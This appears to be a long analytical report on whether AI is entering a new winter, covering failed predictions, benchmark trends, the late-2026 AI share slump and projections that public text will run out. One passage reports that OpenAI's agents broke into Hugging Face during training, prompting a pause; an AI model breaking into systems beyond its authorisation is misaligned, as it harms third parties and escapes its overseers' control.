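| Date | Author | Claim as worded or reported | What would test it | Outcome |
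|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2018 | Marcus | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | Whether deep-learning systems kept improving | Wrong |
| Jan 2018 | Marcus | It "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI | AGI from deep learning alone | Open |
| May 2018 | Piekniewski | A winter is coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later" | A sharp fall in funding and interest within a few years | Wrong about "sooner" |
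| Jan 2020 | BBC | Hype "might be about to start cooling off" | Public and commercial interest after 2020 | Wrong |
| Mar 2022 | Marcus in Nautilus | "we may already be running into scaling limits" | Scores of larger models | Wrong |
| Mar 2022 | Marcus in Nautilus | Larger models are "more fluent, but no more trustworthy" | Rates of false statements and failed tasks | Partly right: models improved, but the faults remain |
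| 2023 | Eden, in *The prospect of an AI winter* | AI systems won't get much better | Scores after 2023 | Wrong |
| Nov 2024 | Sutskever, to Reuters | Results of scaling up pretraining have plateaued | Loss of later pretrained models | Probably wrong as a lasting limit |
| Nov 2024 | Marcus, on his blog | Language models "have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns" | The rate of improvement before and after | Wrong if it meant a slowdown |
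| Sep 2026 | LeCun, in Alliancy | Language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence | AGI from a language model | Open |
| Nov 2026 | Stanford AI100, in Constantin | Scaling is hitting limits | Scores of larger models from 2027 | Too early |

### The measured record

Four measures support these verdicts. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them.

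| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 1% (March 2025) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | About 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) |

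The best ECI score rose faster after the warnings of late 2024 than before them. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored 142.3. The best score had risen by 16.5 points in the 21 months since GPT-4, and it rose by 24.7 points in the next 21 months. Epoch's editions of the index differ by a few tenths of a point, too little to affect this comparison.

Each test has faults, though. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026. Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50, so the two scores in the table come from different tests. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, solved 42 of the 43. If there had still been 50 problems and it had failed the other seven, it would have scored 84%. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, so its models' scores should be treated with caution.

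*Contamination*, in which a model's training data includes the test, is better documented in programming. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, after an audit in February 2026 found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The software around a model can also change its score. On ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison. Even that was a large gain over the best score in March, which was 0.5%.

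METR's measure requires more explanation. METR times people on tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). With k = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours. METR found about the same for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that model's 80% horizon as four hours.

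METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR considers estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. Nearly all the tasks involve programming or AI research (The Star, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, 2026). Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph. The trend is good evidence that AI progress in programming has not stalled, but poor evidence about other work.

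Later results point the same way. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5, and in its own tests the score on a set of hard programming tasks rose from 62.3% to 69.9%. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists these figures as the company's claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

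Mowshowitz also reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If other mathematicians confirm the result, it will be better evidence of AI progress than any test score, since nobody could have leaked the answer.

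Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and that in September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses were not a stall, because OpenAI made them out of concern about what its models could already do, not because training had stopped improving them.

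### Forecasters who expected too little

People with no stake in an AI winter have also underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

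Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and continuing the long-run trend would have brought it to just under 20 hours by year-end. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

### Where the optimists failed

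The sceptics' predictions about products were much more accurate. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) lists the targets of the time for fully autonomous cars: Elon Musk had said they would be on the road in 2018, General Motors aimed for 2019 and Ford for 2021. All three dates passed without a car that could drive itself everywhere. Piekniewski had pointed out that Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a human taking over. He was right about the timetable, although Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

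Hinton told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. Six years later, Marcus noted in Nautilus that it had not replaced a single radiologist. Reading scans is only part of the job, and the systems Marcus described used images but could interpret little or none of the patient's written history. Mistakes in radiology or driving can also kill people, so a system that is right most of the time may be of little use.

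The same problem affects language models. A contributor to the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50% success rate is transformative for a researcher who checks every result but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Even 80% is low for work with several stages. If five independent stages each succeed 80% of the time, all five succeed only 33% of the time.

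### Test scores and useful work

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how often their agents succeed at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) explains that even work that looks finished may need substantial correction.

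Naam calculates from such data that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks that take people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even with a full tenfold adjustment, the estimates would still be three or four times as long as Naam's.

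The published figures also suggest that task length is only part of the difficulty. Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's two October rates roughly fit METR's formula with k at about 0.65 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. With k that low, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents fail at a fair number of short tasks too. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. He is right that those forecasts are misleading about real work, but success rates doubled in seven months, which does not suggest a stall.

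He criticizes *AI 2027* most harshly. The original version of this scenario, published in 2025, predicted that agents would by now complete tasks that take people several months. That forecast was over a hundred times too high for real research work, although *AI 2027* had based it on METR-style tasks and warned that real work might differ.

Outside the laboratories the results are weaker still. In April 2026 AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects and still struggled with invented facts, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). Some of METR's November tasks called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Mowshowitz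 writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Marcus's prediction that larger models would remain unreliable has therefore held up well, even though they now succeed at far more.

### Can this method reach human-level intelligence?

LeCun argues that a system trained on text learns too little about the physical world, and that machines need video and other sensory data to learn how the world behaves. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and in September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. High test scores do not refute either view, because a model could score near the maximum on every existing mathematics test and still fail at plumbing, or at a job that takes a person a year to learn.

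The harder problem is deciding what counts as deep learning alone. Leading systems now write and run programs, search the web and submit proofs to a checker, and these tools all manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Marcus can reasonably say that deep learning is being supplemented, as he said it must be. His opponents can answer that the network learned when to use the tools, much as people use calculators, and that nobody had to build rules into it by hand. If AGI came from such a system, both sides could claim to have been right. LeCun's claim is easier to test, because researchers can check whether a system trained mainly on text learns to handle the physical world as well as a person does.

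## Whether the fall in AI investment of late 2026 is a new winter

Shares in AI companies fell steeply in October and November 2026, while the models were still improving. A winter lasts for years, so two months of falling share prices can't show that one has begun. The fall could start a winter, because a company whose shares are falling finds it harder to raise money and may then spend less on AI. By early December there was little sign that this had happened.

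### What fell

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached a record share price on 6 October and then led the market down. By 23 October the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had lost 14% in a month. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had lost over 38%, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost about 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020 according to International Business Times' *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat*. On 25 November the index briefly stood 20% below its record close, the usual threshold for a bear market, as *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent* (2026) reported.

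Stocks have since recovered part of the loss. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's 4 December close as 24,186.78, about 7% above its 20 November close. The chip index fell 6.4% that day but was still up 32% for the year.

Figures for the AI companies themselves are less certain. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, reports that Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks. An investor's column in NDTV Profit (2026) puts the average fall in specialist AI shares at 53%, but it doesn't list the companies or explain its method, so the figure is weak evidence.

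### One company's scandal and doubts about revenue

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of two affairs, one with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nobody has proved the spying allegation. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% that day, but those of its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose more than 4%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List* (2026). Investors who had lost faith in AI chips would have sold the rivals too. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, Nvidia rose 31% and the Nasdaq 6.5%, so news about Huang caused some of the index's swings.

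The scandal cannot explain how the fall began, though, because chip shares had already been falling for a month when Huang apologised to employees on 8 November. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had dropped 6.4% on 5 November. Proposed tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates also hurt shares generally, and the November elections showed that many voters oppose new data centres.

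Doubts about revenue have a firmer basis. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in *annualised revenue*, a projection of recent sales over a full year. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In October it had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The Journal's sources largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, so a model can do well on tests and still disappoint paying customers. OpenAI is now seeking $20 billion from investors, down from at least $30 billion earlier.

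Fears about AI revenue explain the early weeks of the fall better than the scandal does. An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* attributes "the whole selloff" to them, but that is too simple, given how Nvidia's rivals traded on the day Huang resigned.

Both kinds of cause contributed to the bankruptcy of Character.ai, a chatbot service that filed for protection from its creditors in October. Its own troubles were lawsuits from families and several American states over alleged harm to children, and the loss of its founders, whom Google hired away in 2024. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that it was also losing $8–9 million a month because of the cost of computing and skilled staff. It had about 12 million active users, so it was losing roughly 70 cents per user each month, and it never found a way to recover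 that money.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November is the best evidence that investors are not abandoning AI in general, and so against a new winter. It raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market debut, and another $26 billion from private buyers, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The shares fell below their offer price of $83 within a week but were 45% above it by 3 December.

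Professional investors have nevertheless become more cautious. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers from 6 to 12 November, the share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* presents this as a judgement on AI spending, but in Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* the answer concerns capital spending in general. More specifically, 52% of managers expected at least one *hyperscaler*, a company that runs data centres on a vast scale, to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30% in October. Most managers answered before Huang resigned, and all of them answered before Nvidia's latest results.

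### Revenue against spending

Those results covered the quarter to 25 October, when Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). AI companies were therefore still increasing their chip purchases when share prices began to fall. After their third-quarter results, Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). These plans total about $745 billion, and Bank of America thinks hyperscalers could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027.

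The revenue is large too, but much smaller than the spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month before. Together with OpenAI's $50 billion, that is about 18% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend this year. Adding the hyperscalers' own AI sales would count some money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pay much of their revenue to the companies that supply their computing.

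Companies have several years to recover what they spend in one. The Business Times column estimates that an AI chip stays economically useful for two to five years. If all $745 billion went on equipment that lasted five years, its owners would need about $149 billion a year to recover the money, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. If the equipment lasted two years, they would need about $373 billion a year. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because buildings last longer than chips and some of the equipment runs search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But they cover only one year's purchases, and the companies plan to buy more next year.

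Some of the revenue also comes from inside the industry. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Such sales can grow for a while even if the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that must eventually pay for it all spend no more than they do now.

Borrowing makes the arrangement more fragile. Hyperscalers issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. The Business Times column argues that trouble could come without a collapse in spending, because interest payments are fixed and the loans rely on forecasts that spending will keep accelerating.

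### 1987, or railways and fibre

The earlier winters hit a much smaller business. In 1973, AI research was funded mostly by grants and had hardly any paying users, so comparing revenue with that year makes little sense. Companies spent roughly $3 billion on AI in 1985, at today's prices. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of September, 11,900 customers had each brought it at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier. Alphabet claims a billion users for its Gemini chatbot, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

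A large business can still fail. Customers stopped buying Lisp machines in 1987 because cheaper products could do the same work, and today's AI developers face a version of that danger. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. A customer who can wait four months may not need to pay OpenAI or Anthropic. That would hurt the companies' investors badly, but customers would go on using AI, as they went on using computers after the Lisp machine makers failed.

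Sceptical investors more often compare the boom to railways and optical fibre. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, but the lines remained. Telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, yet by 2001 only a small percentage of the fibre laid in America was in use. Several of the companies went bankrupt, but the same cables now carry internet traffic. This history comes from the Business Times column, which gives no sources for it, though the outline is familiar. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has an obvious interest in the conclusion, draws the same lesson in the Los Angeles Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*. He says there was "clearly a lot of excess investment" in the internet, but nobody doubts its importance.

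The comparison fails in two ways. Fibre lasts for decades, so buyers who picked up bankrupt networks cheaply could wait for traffic to grow, whereas AI chips may be obsolete before demand catches up. An AI bust would leave behind mostly the trained models, the methods for making them, and the buildings with their power connections. The second difference favours the AI companies. Much of the fibre lay idle in 2001, but in June 2026 Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens from AI models was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- or fourfold.

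That demand is at today's prices, which don't always cover developers' costs. OpenAI is still making steep operating losses, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic's widely reported net loss of $104 billion for nine months is a poor guide to its operating results. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) explains that $94.3 billion of it came from revaluing financing agreements as the company became more valuable. If developers had to raise prices to make a profit, some of the demand would disappear. For now, the railway comparison fits better than the comparison with 1987, because customers are buying more AI each year while investors worry about who will profit from it.

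### Where the money went after earlier busts

The Chinese study of 914 companies suggests a third possibility, that money moves from one part of AI to another. It groups the companies by theme, such as computer vision or self-driving cars, and compares each theme's funding with the previous year's. In 14 of 84 comparisons, funding fell by more than half. Funding for computer vision peaked in 2020 and fell 67% over the next two years. Funding for self-driving cars fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then rose to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

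Total private investment in AI was far steadier. According to Stanford AI Index figures reproduced by Huxiu, its largest annual fall since 2013 was 22%, in 2022. That is well short of the fall of at least half that *The prospect of an AI winter* uses as its test. The study finds only one period, the late 1980s, when money and people left AI at the same time. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

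These findings need some caution. 动察Beating, an account on the Chinese app WeChat, published the study itself, and the business site Huxiu reprinted it. The study took its companies from industry rankings, stock-exchange lists and databases of failed firms, so it probably missed many obscure failures.

One of the paper's headline figures is also easy to misread. The paper collects 239 public promises about AI with a target year and reports that companies, researchers and governments kept about 10% on time. That 10% is 13 of the 124 promises for which it gives outcomes. Of the other 111, 5 were kept late, 17 were partly kept and 89 were not kept. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, and 95 concerned self-driving cars, so the rate is a better guide to that industry than to AI as a whole.

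Investors may also find it harder this time to move money from one area of AI to another. Developers of the most advanced models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $294 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the study. No other part of AI could easily absorb that much. AI's share of American venture capital has risen from 35% in 2021 to 83% now, and much of the other money going into AI comes from hyperscalers' profits and bonds, which private investment figures exclude. Investors who gave up on the leading models would probably have to put their money outside AI.

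### From money to capability

Investment improves models mainly by paying for chips. Investors and lenders fund data centres, more chips allow a larger training run in the same time, and the scaling law predicts a lower loss from the larger run. Falling share prices take a while to affect this spending because companies have already signed contracts. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing, with some $70 billion due within a year. But it warns in its prospectus that if its suppliers lose their financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

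Suppose that the computing used for the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. Suppose also that better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as productive each year. Both rates are only illustrative. Together they multiply *effective computing*, the amount that the old algorithms would have needed for the same result, by 5 × 3 = 15 a year. Researchers usually track such growth on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as an equal step. If computing stopped growing and algorithms kept improving, the remaining share of the former yearly rate would be:

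ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.099 / 2.708 ≈ 0.41

Progress would continue at about 40% of its former rate, so what used to take one year would take about two and a half. The same calculation works for milder and harsher cases.

| Training computing each year | Algorithmic gain each year | Share of former rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 5 times | 3 times | 100% |
| Grows 2 times | 3 times | 66% |
| Stays level | 3 times | 41% |
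| Falls by half | 3 times | 15% |
| Stays level | 1.7 times | 20% |

If spending levelled off, computing capacity would still grow at first. A company that spends the same amount every year keeps adding chips to those it already has, and the newer ones usually do more work per dollar. Its capacity would stop growing only when new purchases only replaced the chips it was retiring.

The 41% is probably too high, because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more chips. Researchers find better algorithms by training many trial models, including large ones, because some ideas that work in small models don't work at scale. They would also compete for chips with paying customers, whom a company short of money might serve first. If this halved the rate of algorithmic progress on the logarithmic scale, only a fifth of the former overall rate of progress would remain, as the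 last row of the table shows. A shortage of chips might instead push researchers to look harder for savings, so the true figure depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing.

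## The projection that public text will run out, and the replies to it

Developers may run short of text even if they have plenty of money for chips. Forecasting when this might happen requires estimating how much usable text exists and how fast training sets are growing.

The worry arose within months of the Chinchilla paper. In June 2022, *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, a post on Windows on Theory, listed running out of data among the obstacles to human-level AI and suggested video, images and simulations as possible ways around this. A month later, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the idea popular with "chinchilla's wild implications", arguing that data, not size, now limited language models and that the largest models of the day were wastefully big. The blogger was more cautious about the supply of text, writing that developers might be running out of general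 text but that published papers were too vague to tell.

According to Villalobos and colleagues, the supply estimated in the post was enough to train a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model would have 112 billion parameters and need about 2.2 trillion tokens. Less than two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many.

### How much usable text exists

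*Position*, a 2024 conference paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, gives the most detailed version of the argument and heavily revises their 2022 projection.

They first estimated the number of web pages in Google's index from the frequency of individual words. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The method is rough. Google's interface for programmers, which they used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words.

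An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 438 trillion tokens

The team's simulation, which allowed for uncertainty in these quantities, gave a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of the web is repetitive or exists only to attract search engines, so they assumed that developers could use 10 to 40% of it. They then allowed for training on the same text more than once, which multiplied the estimate by two to five. Starting from 510 trillion tokens, the two low values give 510 × 0.1 × 2 = 102 trillion, and the two high values give 510 × 0.4 × 5 = 1,020 trillion. Epoch AI, where the team worked, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That interval is probably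 too narrow, since the size of the web alone is uncertain by a factor of 16.

### When training sets would catch up

In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, a set of 12 trillion tokens would reach about 398 trillion in four years (12 × 2.4⁴). The supply of text hardly grows in comparison. Google's index has stayed around the same size for about ten years, with some fluctuation, perhaps because old pages disappear as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits what it keeps.

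Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection, which estimates how much text the 20-token rule would require given the computing that developers are likely to have. Their median estimate is that training sets will match the supply of public text in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ operations, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The two figures for the crossing can be checked against each other. Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND and solving for D gives:

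D = √(20C/6) = √(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴

A model trained on 410 trillion tokens would have about 20 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 85,000 times as much computing as training Chinchilla did.

### Why overtraining brings the date forward

Meta overtrained Llama 3 heavily, using about 214 tokens for each of its 70 billion parameters, nearly 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. Villalobos and colleagues modelled this choice as a developer trying to maximise profit:

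I(P − 2N) − 6ND

Here I is the number of tokens that customers buy and P is the price of each, measured in units of computing. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so a developer earns more per token with a smaller model. Customers buy more tokens when the model is better or the price is lower. If they care little about price, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. If they are more price-sensitive, the developer earns most by overtraining the model about fivefold, or about a hundredfold under some assumptions.

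If the developer uses k tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(kC/6). Fivefold overtraining raises k from 20 to 100, which multiplies the text needed for the same computing by √5, or about 2.24. Demand that grows 2.4 times a year takes this long to grow by that much:

ln 2.24 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.92 years

The crossing therefore comes about 11 months earlier, in 2027. Hundredfold overtraining multiplies the text used by ten and brings the date forward by 2.6 years, to 2025. Epoch AI also gives 2027 and 2025.

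To show how much the other assumptions matter, each row of the table repeats the same calculation with only one of them changed. The baseline starts at 12 trillion tokens in 2024 and reaches the crossing at 400 trillion in 2028.

| Change | Effect on the crossing |
|---|---|
| Usable stock is half as large | 0.8 years earlier |
| Usable stock is twice as large | 0.8 years later |
| Usable stock is ten times as large | 2.6 years later |
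| Demand grows 3 times a year | 0.8 years earlier |
| Demand grows 2 times a year | 1.1 years later |
| Demand grows 1.5 times a year | 4.6 years later |

Errors in counting web pages matter little, since a stock twice as large would last less than ten months longer. The growth of demand matters more, and it depends on funding. If investors lost interest and computing for the largest models only doubled each year, then under the 20-token rule, those models would need about 1.4 (√2) times as much text each year. Demand would then not overtake the stock until around 2034.

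### The 2022 version and why the date moved

In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026, with a median date in 2024. They defined high-quality text as the kinds developers then preferred, such as books, scientific papers, news, code, Wikipedia and selected web pages. They estimated that scientific papers contained roughly a trillion words, based on up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words each. They added books and public code, assumed that these three sources made up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, and arrived at a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

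Two findings from 2023 explain most of why the projected exhaustion date moved from 2024 to 2028. Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than hand-picked collections, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times as large. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Together these multiply the stock by 10 to 25, which delays the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years if data use grows 2.4-fold a year.

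The 2022 forecast was right about demand. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which exceeded the forecast's estimate of all high-quality text in about the year the team had expected. But the team was wrong to think that little good text would be left. Its central estimate of the usable stock rose about thirtyfold in 19 months, and the low end of the new interval is about ten times the old central estimate, so another large revision would not be surprising.

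### What the forecasters expected to happen next

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called the assumptions behind their projection "unrealistic" because they left out improvements in how efficiently models use data. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of computing used for training by 2040 at about 20%. That figure is an informed guess from a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff, not an output of the model. Some readers nonetheless took the projection as a prediction that AI progress would end.

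In 2024 they were confident that developers would find substitutes. They did not expect developers to be able to keep training on public human text for another decade, but they thought other sources of data would probably take over before then. They named text written by models, other kinds of data such as video, and more efficient learning as the most likely solutions. They expected little from choosing existing text more carefully, because in the studies they cited this helped less than tripling the dataset would.

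Even without a substitute, developers could go on training larger models on the same text, which the team called *undertraining*. They calculated that with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could provide gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. It would require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and progress would slow for three to six years before levelling off.

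Under the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and a loss of 1.840. No model trained on the same text could get below 1.828, however large it was. By this calculation, progress would stall several years after the text runs out, and only for developers who find nothing else to train on.

### "Peak data"

Sutskever made the shortage sound more immediate at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, when he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data". He still expected superintelligent systems eventually, so he was not predicting a stall. He discussed what might come next, including AI agents, synthetic data and using more computing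 power when a model answers.

People still write, so the amount of data is still growing. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the total stock of language data grew by about 7% a year. But demand more than doubles every year, so Sutskever's broader point holds.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops language models, went further in a livestreamed interview in January 2025, saying that AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024. He gave no figures. He proposed synthetic data as the answer, with models writing material and grading themselves. His claim was almost certainly wrong about public text as a whole, because the largest training sets that Villalobos and colleagues recorded in 2024 were only about a twentieth of their estimate of the effective stock. It is more plausible for the best sources, such as encyclopaedias and textbooks, which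 are a small part of the web and were already available to every developer.

### People learn from far less text

Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that a person hears roughly 100 million words in a lifetime. This is probably too low, because someone who hears 16,000 words a day reaches that total at age 17. But even a billion words, or about 1.25 billion tokens, is only one twelve-thousandth the size of Llama 3's training set.

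People who doubt the data wall conclude that far more efficient learning must be possible, because human brains already do it. A shortage of text would then limit only today's training methods, which researchers can improve but had little reason to until recently. Villalobos and colleagues pointed out that unlabelled data had never been scarce, so easy ways to use less of it probably remain. They cited EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to play Atari games well from about two hours of experience, a tiny fraction of what earlier programs had needed.

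One objection is that children do not start from nothing. In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in early 2026, Dario Amodei said that evolution gives the brain much of its structure, whereas a language model starts as random numbers. He thinks pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. But evolution cannot have passed down anything like a library. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, and most of them have nothing to do with language. People more likely inherit an efficient way of learning than a stock of facts.

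The comparison also exaggerates the gap. Children learn from seeing, touching and moving things as well as from hearing words. And some of the extra text a language model is trained on goes toward learning more languages and subjects than any adult knows.

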